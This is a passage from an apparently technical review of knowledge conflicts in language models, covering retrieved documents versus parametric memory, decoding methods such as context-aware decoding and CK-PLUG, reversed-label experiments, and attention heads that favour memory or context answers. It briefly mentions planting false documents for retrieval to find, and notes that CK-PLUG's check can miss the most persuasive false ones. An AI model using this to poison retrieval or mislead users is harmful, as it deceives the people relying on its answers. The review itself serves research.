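The first term is the share of cases in which the model ignores a correct document, and the second is the share in which it adopts a wrong one. Raising d, the rate at which the model follows the document, always reduces the first and increases the second. If the document is right 80 percent of the time, a model that follows it 90 percent of the time makes errors in 8 + 18 = 26 percent of cases. Lowering d to 60 percent reduces errors from adopting wrong documents from 18 to 12 percent, but raises errors from ignoring correct ones from 8 to 32 percent, for a total of 44 percent. If documents are right only 30 percent of the time, the lower d is better, with errors in 54 percent of cases instead of 66.

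How much a retrieval-augmented model should trust retrieved documents over its parametric knowledge depends on the quality of the search, which can vary from one question to the next. People exploit models that trust retrieved documents too much by planting false ones where a search will find them.

The trade-off is this strict only because the model in the example can't distinguish correct documents from wrong ones. A model that can distinguish them will follow the correct ones more often, and can reduce both failures. Claude Opus did this better than GPT-4o in *ClashEval*, and the Bayesian standard discussed earlier is a rule for doing it. A method that only makes a model rely more, or less, on its documents reduces one failure but increases the other.

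### Amplifying the document

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) developed context-aware decoding in *Trusting Your Evidence* because models sometimes ignored documents in the prompt. In their example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers that the country has won two.

The method doesn't change the weights. At each step, it runs the model once with the document and once without it, and gives each possible next token y the score

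P(y | document, question)^(1+a) / P(y | question)^a

It then rescales the scores so that they add up to one. The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose that with the document the memory answer has a probability of 0.6 and the context answer 0.4, while without it they have 0.9 and 0.1. With a = 1, the scores are

memory answer: 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4

context answer: 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6

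After rescaling, the memory answer has a probability of 0.2 and the context answer 0.8, so the model now follows the document.

In effect, the method counts the document twice. Without the document, the odds were 9 to 1 in favor of the memory answer. With it, they fell sixfold to 1.5 to 1, and the method applies the same drop again, to 0.25 to 1. This correction is sensible if the model gives documents too little weight, but a model that already weighed the document correctly would now treat it as if a second, independent source had confirmed it.

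The formula doesn't account for whether the document is true. If the memory answer in the example is right, ordinary decoding would have produced it, and the adjustment replaces it with a wrong answer. This can happen even when the model is almost sure of the memory answer. Suppose that answer has a probability of 0.99 without the document and 0.90 with it, and the context answer has the remaining probability. The scores are 0.9²/0.99 ≈ 0.82 for the memory answer and 0.1²/0.01 = 1 for the context answer, so after normalization the context answer has a probability of 0.55.

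In one test of context-aware decoding, Shi and colleagues used passages from Longpre and colleagues in which a random wrong name replaced the right one, and they counted the wrong name as the correct answer. The method raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6 to 37.7 percent, which means the model repeated the wrong name almost four times as often. Shi and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it is one if the document deserves trust.

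The method also helped with true documents, raising LLaMA-30B's accuracy on the original passages from 23.8 to 34.0 percent. Accuracy fell slightly in Flan-T5, from 85.5 to 82.5 percent in the larger version, though that model had already been trained on these questions. Summaries became more faithful to their articles in all eight models. The method suits summarization because a summary should report what the article states, even if the article is wrong.

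### An adjustable balance

*Parameters vs. Context* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CK-PLUG, which can make a model rely more on the document or more on its parametric knowledge. CK-PLUG also runs the model with and without the document, but intervenes only at tokens where the document makes the model less certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the first example above, the entropy rises from 0.47 bits without the document to 0.97 bits with it, so CK-PLUG treats the token as a conflict.

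It then combines two scores for each likely token. The first is the log of the token's probability without the document, log P(y | question). The second is the log of the factor by which the document changed that probability, log [P(y | document, question) / P(y | question)]. The first score is weighted by α, a setting between 0 and 1, and the second by 1 − α. The table shows the results for the example.

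| Method | Memory answer | Context answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding with the document | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Context-aware decoding, a = 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| CK-PLUG, α = 0 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| CK-PLUG, α = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| CK-PLUG, α = 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

At α = 1, the model ignores the document at these tokens. At α = 0, only the change caused by the document matters. At α = 0.5, the model ranks the answers in the same order as with ordinary decoding, but their probabilities are more even.

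Bi and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions passages with swapped facts. For LLaMA3-8B, M_R ranged from 9.9 percent at α = 0 to 71.9 percent at α = 1. The abstract gives the baseline as 42.1 percent, but the results table lists that figure for α = 0.5 and 43.5 percent for the unmodified model. The two are probably close because α = 0.5 mostly leaves the top answer unchanged. The rates of memory answers and context answers for Mistral-7B add up to 104.8 percent, so a reply can count as both.

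The wide range shows that the operator can control the balance, but not that the model makes better decisions. The operator still has to choose α, and the best value depends on how good the documents are. The method also has an automatic mode, which gives more weight to whichever source leaves the model more certain. With ordinary retrieved passages, this mode changed LLaMA3-8B's accuracy from 45.2 to 46.5 percent on Natural Questions, from 43.1 to 46.7 on questions that require several facts, and from 86.4 to 86.1 on fact verification. The effects are small, perhaps because a model's certainty is only a rough guide to whether it is right.

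CK-PLUG's test detects a conflict when a document makes the model less certain, so it can also miss the most effective false documents. Suppose a document lowers the probability of the memory answer from 0.9 to 0.05 and raises that of the context answer from 0.1 to 0.95. The model now favors the context answer, but it is more certain than before, so the entropy falls and CK-PLUG doesn't intervene.

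These are two of many techniques, which range from changing the prompt to changing the inside of the network. Augenstein reports that her group compared a wide range of them and found that none was clearly best. Larger models used context better on average, but a smaller model could outperform them when used with the technique that suited it best.

### Telling the user about the conflict

A system could also tell the user that its sources disagree instead of choosing a side, but it would first have to notice the disagreement. Chen and colleagues found that the model's confidence was little help in detecting conflicts. Even after they altered every passage that contained the answer, the model's confidence in the original answer fell for only 52 percent of the Natural Questions examples. They also trained a separate program to decide when the system should decline to answer. A version trained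 on conflicts made by swapping names was right on 98.6 percent of conflicts of that kind, but on only 13.6 percent of those caused by ambiguous questions.

*Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) argues that models should inform users about a conflict, cite the sources and let them decide. The paper tested this with 5,152 questions about things that share a name. One question, about George Washington's occupation, came with passages about the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. A reply counted as correct only if it included the answers for all of them. GPT-3.5 scored 97.9 percent when given one passage at a time but 36.0 percent when given them together. Warning it about conflicts and giving it examples raised the lower score to 58.9 percent. Llama 3 70B scored 83.8 percent with the passages together and no warning.

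These conflicts are between documents. To report a conflict between the documents and the model's parametric knowledge, a system would also need the answer the model would give without the documents, for example from a closed-book test run in the background.

Some newer methods calculate such information but don't pass it on to the user. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores how relevant a passage is, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer without it. The paper calls the system transparent, but the system feeds the scores to the model to guide its answer. A product could also show them to the user. The reported benefits are doubtful. According to the abstract, misleading passages overrode correct answers less often with this system, but the results table shows the opposite if its labels are right.

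*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) uses a test better suited to this question. Each of five models first answers a multiple-choice question five times without a document, which shows whether it knows the answer. It then receives a passage that contradicts the answer and must write a justification of two to four sentences before it picks an option. The justification lets the model mention the disagreement, which it could not do if it answered with only a letter.

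## When instructions and examples contradict trained habits

When a retrieved document conflicts with what a model learned in training, the conflict is usually about facts. A prompt can also contradict a trained habit, such as doing arithmetic in base ten or labeling good reviews "positive".

When an instruction conflicts with a model's usual procedure, the usual answer may be correct only by convention. A document that names London as the capital of Poland is wrong, because the capital is Warsaw. But 46 + 27 makes 73 only because people normally write numbers in base ten. In base 9, each place is worth nine times the place to its right, so six plus seven is one nine and four left over, and the sum is 74. An instruction to use base 9 sets the rules of the task and shouldn't be weighed as evidence against a prior. A model that understands it should give 74 no matter how common 73 is.

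Two kinds of cases are less clear. Worked examples imply a rule without stating it, so a model could reasonably take a strange label for a mistake. Some claims about procedures are also factual claims, such as that a programming language has dropped a certain function.

### Reversed labels

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested whether examples in a prompt can override a model's labeling habits. Each prompt contained 16 examples of each of two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, followed by a new item to label. In the main test, they reversed every label in the examples but scored the answers against the normal labels. A model that ignores the examples keeps its usual accuracy, and one that adopts the reversed labels falls below 50 percent.

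Averaged over six tasks, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3 percent with normal labels and 22.5 percent with reversed ones. Reversing every answer would have given it 9.7 percent, so it adopted most of the new mapping. The lowest score with reversed labels in Google's PaLM family was 31 percent, but the instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. Small models hardly changed their answers.

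The researchers conclude that the ability to override a habit emerges as models get larger. The PaLM models are the best evidence for this because they differ only in size. The other comparisons are weaker. GPT-3's performance fell only to chance, even at about 175 billion parameters, and the researchers count that version as "small" because it behaved like the small models, which makes the argument partly circular. OpenAI had also not published the size of text-davinci-002.

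### Why random labels cost so little

A year earlier, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, 16 examples with randomly chosen labels. Performance was only 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels, and well above what the models achieved without examples. Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered the performance of several of the models by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the text. The models seemed to use the examples to identify what kind of text to expect and which labels were available, but to rely on what they had learned in training to match texts to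 labels.

But random labels don't test whether a model can override a habit, because they offer no other rule to follow. Take a reader who starts with a 1 percent chance that the labels are reversed and expects 90 percent of labels to fit whichever rule is in force. After r examples that fit the reversed rule and u that fit the usual one, the odds that the labels are reversed are

(1/99) × 9^(r − u)

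Random labels split about evenly between correct and reversed. With eight of each, the odds of reversal are still 1 to 99, so the reader should go on labeling as usual. With only three examples, all reversed, the odds are 729 to 99, or about 7 to 1 in favor of reversal. The reader would therefore react strongly to reversed labels but hardly at all to random ones.

Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong, which comes closer to a real conflict. The 774-million-parameter MetaICL kept at least 92 percent of the benefit of examples. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, kept 97 percent of the benefit on multiple-choice tasks but lost nearly 10 points on classification. These results fit the later finding that small models mostly follow their trained habits.

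Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured probabilities as well as accuracy, and added examples until the context window was full. Whenever a model given normal labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the right answer, even when accuracy barely changed. They argue that the earlier study saw so little effect because it didn't measure probabilities, stopped at 16 examples, and included only one model with more than 20 billion parameters. On some tasks, its models may also have been close to guessing even with normal labels.

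They also tested a mapping that no model could have seen in training. The models were given labeled examples of private messages that two of the researchers had sent each other, and had to work out which of the two had written a new message. All but one beat chance, so models can learn a mapping from the context alone.

Models learned reversed labels well enough to beat chance, but they remained less certain of their answers than with normal labels, and adding examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. The reader in the calculation above, by contrast, would end up equally certain under either rule. When the labels were "A" and "B", models learned both assignments equally well, so the difficulty comes from what "positive" and "negative" already mean. Telling the models about the reversal helped at first but made no difference once there were many examples. After equal numbers of normal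 and reversed examples, models favored whichever rule had come last.

The three studies are mostly compatible. Random labels give a model little reason to drop its habit. Consistently reversed labels can change its answers, but the habit still makes it less certain of the new ones. The studies disagree about small models. Wei and colleagues found that small models couldn't reverse their answers, while Kossen and colleagues say their results don't support this. But Kossen and colleagues' smallest models had 7 billion parameters, compared with about 350 million in the smallest GPT-3 model, so "small" referred to different sizes in the two studies.

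### Famous phrases with a different ending

*Memo Trap*, a set of 936 items, tests whether a language model follows an instruction that contradicts a familiar phrase. One prompt is 'Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow', and the test compares the probabilities the model gives to "heavy" and to "fonder", the usual ending. *Memo Trap* was one of 11 winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). People agreed with the intended answers on every item they checked. In almost every model family, larger models did worse, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

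Two other winning tasks worked similarly. One redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. The other asked the model to repeat a sentence with a mistake in it, such as "prios" for "priors", and larger models corrected the mistake more often. McKenzie and colleagues attribute all three results to a strong prior. A larger model has learned its training text better, so it gives the usual continuation a higher probability, which makes it harder for the instruction to change the output.

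The researchers list as a limitation of *Memo Trap* that a model could choose "fonder" as the start of a longer ending, such as "fonder and the suitcase heavy", although the printed options end with a period, which should rule this out. A longer ending can't explain the π task, where either 4 or 3 is a complete answer.

The downward trend also reversed on six of the eleven tasks in sufficiently large models, according to *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). With one worked example in the prompt, performance on every task turned upward or stayed flat. On *Memo Trap*, the largest PaLM model improved only slightly and was still below chance. The effect of one example suggests that some failures came from an unclear request, especially since most of these models had no training in following instructions. But an early fine-tuned version of GPT-4 also failed, and fine-tuning made the copying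 errors worse in two other model families.

### Familiar tasks under new rules

Arithmetic, unlike a fixed phrase such as "Absence makes the heart grow fonder", is a skill that a model ought to be able to apply under new conditions. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered the rules of 11 familiar tasks and compared how GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 scored on the original and altered versions. The altered versions included arithmetic in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, a version of Python in which list indices start at 1 instead of 0, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and guitars with unusual tunings.

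Scores fell consistently under the altered rules but mostly stayed above chance. In some arithmetic tests, they dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Giving GPT-4 sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap between its scores in base ten and in other bases, but the gap remained large for bases 9, 11 and 16, and the improvement was leveling off as examples were added. Asking the models to reason step by step usually helped but didn't close the gap.

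Some of the drop could be because the altered tasks are harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and people would also slow down on them. Other comparisons suggest that habit plays a part. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. On a retuned guitar, GPT-4 did best with the most popular alternative tuning. In logic problems, all the models were more accurate when the premises were true in the real world, although whether a premise is true doesn't affect what follows from it.

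Wu and colleagues think that models both reason and recite. Problems that were harder under normal rules were usually harder under altered ones too, as one would expect if models used some of the same skill for both.

### Altered puzzles and reasoning models

All of these models are now old, and newer ones write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This could help them detect that a question is unusual. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues tested this possibility with 812 trivial counting questions written to look like famous paradoxes. One question states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7 percent chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are (one).

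Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 often attempted the famous problem instead. In their written reasoning, they typically began by noting a resemblance to the birthday paradox and then applied its mathematics. Claude Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate when given more room to reason. Adding irrelevant puzzles to the prompt made o3 more accurate. The researchers attribute this to the extra text hiding the resemblance, which left o3 to answer the actual question. This is good evidence that recognizing the puzzle causes the error, since the question itself stayed the same.

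A model can get a strange question wrong by relying too much on the context rather than too little. Gema and colleagues also asked how many fruits there are in "an apple and an orange", with irrelevant statistics in between. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly without reasoning but dropped to 85 to 90 percent when it reasoned at length. There was no famous problem to recall, and the errors came from trying to use everything in the prompt.

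Reasoning models performed hardly any worse on the older prize tasks when they thought for longer, though they didn't necessarily solve them all. Recognizing a familiar problem still misled leading models in mid-2025. Newer models have since replaced them, and these results can't show whether the new ones have the same weakness.

### Code for a function that no longer exists

Programmers meet this kind of conflict whenever a library changes after a model's training. The old function appears throughout the training text, while the prompt may contain only one line about the new one. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) built an artificial version of this situation for three Llama 3 models. Each model first solved a set of Python exercises. The researchers then picked a function or operator that the model had used, told it that Python had removed it, and asked for a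 new solution. In some prompts, they also supplied a replacement that worked identically and was named by adding "new_" to the front of the old name.

When a function had been removed without a replacement, they counted any solution that didn't use it as following the prompt. When there was a replacement, the solution had to use the new function and not the old one. They also tested the same models on false statements about capitals and Olympic winners. The table shows how often the models followed the context.

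| Claim in the prompt | Llama 3 1B (%) | 3B (%) | 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python has removed a function | 5.1 | 15.6 | 17.4 |
| A new function has replaced the old one | 1.9 | 9.4 | 25.7 |
| Python has removed an operator | 5.3 | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| A country has a different capital | 47.7 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| Someone else won an Olympic gold medal | 100.0 | 95.2 | 76.7 |

Even the 8B model usually kept using the function after being told it was no longer available. The true rate of compliance may be even lower than the measured rate, because a second solution can omit a function by chance.

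Naming a replacement didn't make the code more reliable. The 8B model followed the prompt with working code in 14.1 percent of cases, whether or not the prompt named a replacement. Naming one raised its context-following rate, but the increase came from solutions that failed the tests. In another 13.8 percent of cases, it used the old and new functions together, and all of those solutions failed. The 3B model followed the prompt with working code in 11.1 percent of cases without a replacement and 4.1 percent with one.

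The removals were invented, which makes the results harder to interpret. Some prompts presented the change as a fact about Python, some as part of the most recent version, and some as part of an imaginary language. There is good reason to doubt that Python has removed a basic operator, but an imaginary language can have any rules. The published rates combine all three kinds of prompt, so they don't show whether models ignored the change because it was implausible or because of trained habits. Code that used the "removed" function also counted as correct if it passed the ordinary tests. A real library change would make that code fail and would usually come with documentation.

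### Are more capable models more flexible?

These findings may mean that more capable models are better at overriding habits but less likely to follow context that contradicts facts they have learned well. The Llama results fit this pattern. From the 1B to the 8B model, the context-following rate rose for all three kinds of change to Python but fell from 47.7 to 0.5 percent for capitals. Bae and colleagues draw the general conclusion that larger models keep more closely to their parametric knowledge, but their code results show the opposite.

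The comparison is weakened because each model was tested on conflicts built from its own first solutions. A larger model may also follow the prompt more often because it can write the same program in more ways. A small model that can sort a list in only one way can't easily avoid that method.

Other evidence contradicts both parts of the summary. Larger models were worse at overriding the habits of finishing a quotation and correcting a typo. Greater capability also doesn't reliably protect a well-learned fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are far more capable than Llama 3 8B, yet they accepted a lone false sentence almost every time in Jeripity Venkata's tests.

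The amount and kind of context may explain these results better than the difference between habits and facts. The models that adopted reversed labels were given 32 examples, while each *Memo Trap* prompt had a single instruction just before the opening words of a famous quotation. Adding one example stopped or reversed the decline on the prize tasks. It probably also matters whether the habit is a general rule or an exact string of words the model has seen many times.

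Conclusions also depend on the measure. A model whose accuracy drops from 95 to 60 percent under new rules loses more than one that drops from 60 to 45, but it is still the better model under the new rules. GPT-4 was the most accurate at placing objects on a map with normal compass directions and lost the most when the directions changed. Kossen and colleagues used entropy to measure how much less certain models were with reversed labels than with normal ones. From the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this gap shrank from 0.52 to 0.17 for reviews but grew from 0.75 to 1.00 for news topics. The gap for news topics may have grown only because the larger model was more certain with normal labels.

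### Failing to read a rule and failing to act on it

When a model uses a function that its prompt prohibits, the score doesn't show whether the model failed to process the instruction or processed it and followed its trained habit anyway. A clearer prompt could fix the first problem but might not help with the second.

Wu and colleagues tested whether models understood the new rule by asking an easy question whose answer changes under it. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. After 8 comes 10, so a model that answers 9 has not understood the rule. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the main task under the new rule than under the usual one, which suggests that it understood the rule but failed to apply it. The weaker models sometimes failed the checks, so their low scores could come from either problem.

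Their drawing task included a comprehension check in the same answer as the task itself. GPT-4 had to write code for a picture of an object with a line across the top, and then for the same picture turned upside down. It moved the line to the right place but often left the object, such as a house or a penguin, upright. Because it had applied the instruction to the line, the error is hard to explain as a failure to read the instruction.

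A model that answers the easy question correctly may still fail the task, either because the old habit interferes or because the model can't carry out the new procedure at all. An experimenter can separate these explanations by keeping the new rule and removing the old habit. Wei and colleagues did something like this by replacing "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar". If a model learns the mapping with meaningless labels but not with reversed ones, it can learn a new mapping from examples, so the usual meaning of the words must be interfering. The instruction-tuned PaLM models showed this pattern.

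The Python study did not include a check of this kind. It would have been enough to ask each model, after the same prompt, which function it could no longer use. Bae and colleagues instead trained a probe, like the ones used to test for belief. It separated the two classes of coding prompt almost perfectly, but it could have relied on differences in wording rather than on any sign of the conflict, because half of the statements in the data conflicted with the model's knowledge and half were true. When the researchers trained it on questions about capitals and medals and tested it on code, it mostly did no better than chance, although it reached 80.7 percent in one layer of the 8B model, the best result of the 32 layers they tried. Even a probe that reliably detected the conflict would only show that the information had reached the probed layer, not that the model used it to choose its code.

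## How the network settles on one answer

A probe can detect a conflict in a prompt without showing how the network resolves it. To learn what determines the answer, researchers change activity inside the network partway through a run and check whether the answer changes. They have found several parts of the network where such changes can switch the model from its memory answer to the context answer or back. How the network settles on an answer without intervention is less clear.

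### Reading and changing a running model

The final vector in the residual stream is the sum of everything that the attention heads and feed-forward layers have added along the way. The network multiplies this vector by a matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each component contributed to London's lead over Warsaw. Apart from a rescaling step before the multiplication,

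logit(London) − logit(Warsaw) = Σ_c (w_London − w_Warsaw) · c

Here c runs over the outputs of all the components, and w_London and w_Warsaw are the vectors for the two cities. Suppose one head contributes 4 to this difference, another contributes −1.5, and the other components contribute −1 in total. The difference is then 1.5, so London is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as Warsaw.

The logit lens applies the same matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. It shows how each city's score changes from layer to layer. The readings can mislead, especially in early layers, which may hold information in a form that the final matrix doesn't pick up.

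Later layers may cancel a head's output, so a head can make a large contribution without affecting the answer. To test whether a head matters, researchers knock it out by setting its output to zero, or multiply its output by some factor. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy an activation from the first run into the second. If the second run then produces the first prompt's answer, the copied activation carried information that affects the choice.

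### From "Poland" to two capitals

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads, processes such a conflict. They chose questions about capitals that the model could answer on its own and put a false statement before each question. They then disabled the attention or feed-forward outputs of several neighboring layers at a time, and blocked the last position from attending to particular words.

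The results suggest that the model processes the Poland prompt in three stages. Early feed-forward layers would first add related information to the vectors at "Poland" and "London". Attention would then move the relation ("capital of") to the last position, followed by the subject ("Poland"). In the middle and later layers, some attention heads would attend to "London" and copy it, while others would attend to "Poland" and retrieve Warsaw.

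In cases where the model answered from memory, blocking attention from the last position to the false capital made that answer more probable. Blocking attention from the last position to the country's name in the false statement made it less probable. So the false statement also helped the model recall the true capital by mentioning the country.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) traces the recall path in more detail in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. It reports that two heads in layers 9 and 10 attend mainly to the country's name and carry it to the last position. One of them also turns countries into capitals. Its weights produced some capitals even when the researchers gave it a country's initial vector, before any layer had processed it. At least some knowledge of capitals therefore seems to be in the attention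 weights, which fits the earlier doubts that feed-forward layers hold most facts.

The choice becomes visible fairly late. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to 500 prompts per condition in each of 31 models, the largest of which was Qwen3-32B. The scores of the true and false capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Earlier layers may still play a part by preparing the choice in a form that the logit lens can't read.

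Memory can also influence which text a model copies. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL two statements, one naming the true capital and the other a false one, and the model gave the true capital 97.6 percent of the time. They then blocked attention as before and found that the model was copying the capital from the true statement rather than retrieving it from the country's name. When a model's answer agrees with the document that matches its memory, as in the retrieval experiments described earlier, the model may therefore still be copying that answer from the text.

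### A head for place names

Yu and colleagues looked for single heads that control the outcome. They also counted how often the names of countries and cities appear in the Pile, the collection of 210 million documents used to train Pythia. Models gave the true capital more often for countries whose names were common. They repeated the false capital in the prompt less often when its name was common, such as Beijing, than when it was rare, such as Palikir. Perhaps this is because models learn a stronger link between a common capital and its own country, though the study didn't test this. Larger models answered from memory more often, and the increase appeared first for the most common countries.

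The researchers then calculated how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B contributed to the difference between the two cities' logits. They used 100 prompts that had produced memory answers and 100 that had produced context answers. Head 7 in layer 15 consistently favored the true capital, so they called it a memory head. They also found a head in layer 19 that favored the false capital, which they called an in-context head.

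Next, they multiplied one head's value vectors by a factor tuned on those 200 prompts, and ran the model on all 62,992 combinations of country and false capital. With a negative factor for the memory head, context answers rose from 26 to 86.2 percent (the abstract gives 88 percent) and memory answers fell from 43 to 4 percent. The negative factor reversed the head's effect, a stronger intervention than knocking it out. The usual influence of a country's frequency also disappeared.

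The other interventions had much smaller effects. Strengthening the memory head raised memory answers only from 43 to 50 percent, and weakening the in-context head raised them by about 6 points. Strengthening the in-context head raised context answers by 12 points and lowered memory answers by about 20.

The large effect is also hard to interpret. Before the intervention, 31 percent of outputs gave neither city, although the paper states elsewhere that at least 80 percent gave one or the other. Afterward, only about 10 percent gave neither. About 21 points of the 60-point rise in context answers therefore reflect this drop. Most of the outputs that named neither city before the intervention repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda".

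The intervention also changed the form of the answers. Before it, 7,961 outputs began with "The capital of [country] is". Afterward, 57,440 did, and 92 percent of those gave the false capital. Reversing the head may have made the model repeat the sentence from the prompt, including whatever city it contained. Yu and colleagues suggest something similar but didn't test it.

Other results suggest that the head deals with geography rather than memory in general. When the researchers translated its weights into words, they found many place names and nationalities. They also tried the same intervention on CounterFact, whose template facts cover companies, people and other subjects. Context answers and memory answers both became less common there, and more outputs gave neither. Another head, in layer 11, had a similar effect on capitals, but its weights didn't translate into any clear group of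 words.

### Holding back the copied answer

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range of facts with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Here the memory answer is "Apple" and the context answer is "Google". GPT-2 small gave the context answer a higher probability than the memory answer in 96 percent of 10,000 prompts. Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70 percent.

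In GPT-2 small, the logits of both the context answer and the memory answer rose through the layers, and the context answer pulled ahead after the fifth layer. The attention layers contributed more to its lead than the feed-forward layers did. Two heads accounted for about 70 percent of the total contribution from heads that favored the memory answer. Knocking out both reduced memory answers from 4.13 to 0.65 percent.

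These two heads attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than attending to "iPhone" and raising the score of "Apple". The model can therefore give the memory answer because some heads suppress the copied one. Ortu and colleagues strengthened this effect by making the two heads' attention from the last position to the false name five times as large, which raised the share of memory answers from 4 to 50 percent. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30 to 50 percent.

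In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study. The original paper states that each model could complete every sentence correctly without the false statement, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After they removed the prompts it got wrong and added suitable ones, the main result still held. Strengthening the same two heads raised memory answers from 5.0 to 46.2 percent.

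But replacing the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:") produced a similar increase without any change to the network. GPT-2 small then gave the memory answer in 49.8 percent of cases. The original prompt repeats a sentence for the model to complete, which makes copying unusually easy. The prompt's first word also affected the results. With the two heads strengthened, memory answers ranged from 31 percent after "Review" to 50 percent after "Validate".

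According to the paper, combining the question format with the stronger heads gave a memory share of 94 percent, but this figure excludes replies that matched neither answer. Of the 4,329 prompts, 2,751 produced the memory answer, 175 produced the context answer, and about a third produced something else. The memory answer therefore made up about 64 percent of all replies. Such other replies are a natural risk of suppression, since making "Google" less likely makes every other company more likely, not only Apple.

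The results also depended on the subject of the prompt. More than half of the original prompts for GPT-2 were about vehicles or computers, and product names in those fields often contain the company's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", so the model could get the memory answer from the prompt itself. Strengthening the two heads made memory answers the majority in only three subject categories, all related to vehicles or technology.

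The method had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Knocking out the one head that clearly favored the context answer, or strengthening the two that contributed most to the memory answer, raised the share of memory answers from 15 to 22 percent. Newer models may spread the choice between answers over more heads. Dotsinski and colleagues also suggest that the logit lens may have missed the important heads, because about half of each answer's final logit appeared only in the last layer.

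### Heads that change roles

Jin and colleagues divided the important heads in the later layers into memory heads, which retrieve facts from the weights, and context heads, which copy from the prompt. They developed a method called PH3 that ranks the heads by path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one head's effect from those of the others. The operator then chooses which kind to suppress and prunes the highest-ranking heads of that kind, without changing any other weights.

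Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, removing context heads raised the average share of memory answers to questions about capitals from 49.7 to 93.7 percent. Removing memory heads raised the average share of context answers from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. The two starting shares add up to 100 percent, so they appear to leave out replies that gave neither answer.

PH3 assumes that a memory head keeps that role across prompts. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested this with prompts that contained either a single false sentence or a coherent paragraph supporting the same false answer. They knocked out heads in Google's small Gemma model and measured the change in each answer's probability.

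| Head knocked out | False capital, one sentence | True capital, one sentence | False capital, paragraph | True capital, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

With one false sentence, removing any of these heads made the false capital more likely, so all four had been supporting the true one. With a paragraph, two of them had the opposite effect. An operator who removed those two to make the model follow its context would succeed with a short statement and fail with a longer text. (The paper labels all four "context heads", although by Jin and colleagues' definition they act as memory heads in the one-sentence case.)

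Some changes of this kind could occur without any head changing what it does. After a persuasive paragraph, the true capital had a probability of only about 0.03, so damage to almost any part of the network could hardly lower that probability but might easily raise it. This may explain why knocking out nearly any layer's components raised the probability in this condition, while nearly all such knockouts lowered it when the prompt contained no false text. It doesn't explain why only two of the four heads reversed.

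Another problem was that removing more heads at once did not always work better. In the paragraph condition, removing the most helpful head raised the probability of the true capital from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though each of the ten helped when removed alone. A change to an early head alters the input of every later one, so a head that mattered in the original run may do something different once earlier heads have been removed.

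Li and colleagues use a small theoretical model to show how one head can serve both sources. The head gives the copied word an attention score C₁ and the subject of the fact a score C₂. Its other weights turn the first into the context answer with strength C₃ and the second into the memory answer with strength C₄. Because the softmax raises e to the power of each score, the model gives the memory answer if

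exp(C₂) · C₄ > exp(C₁) · C₃

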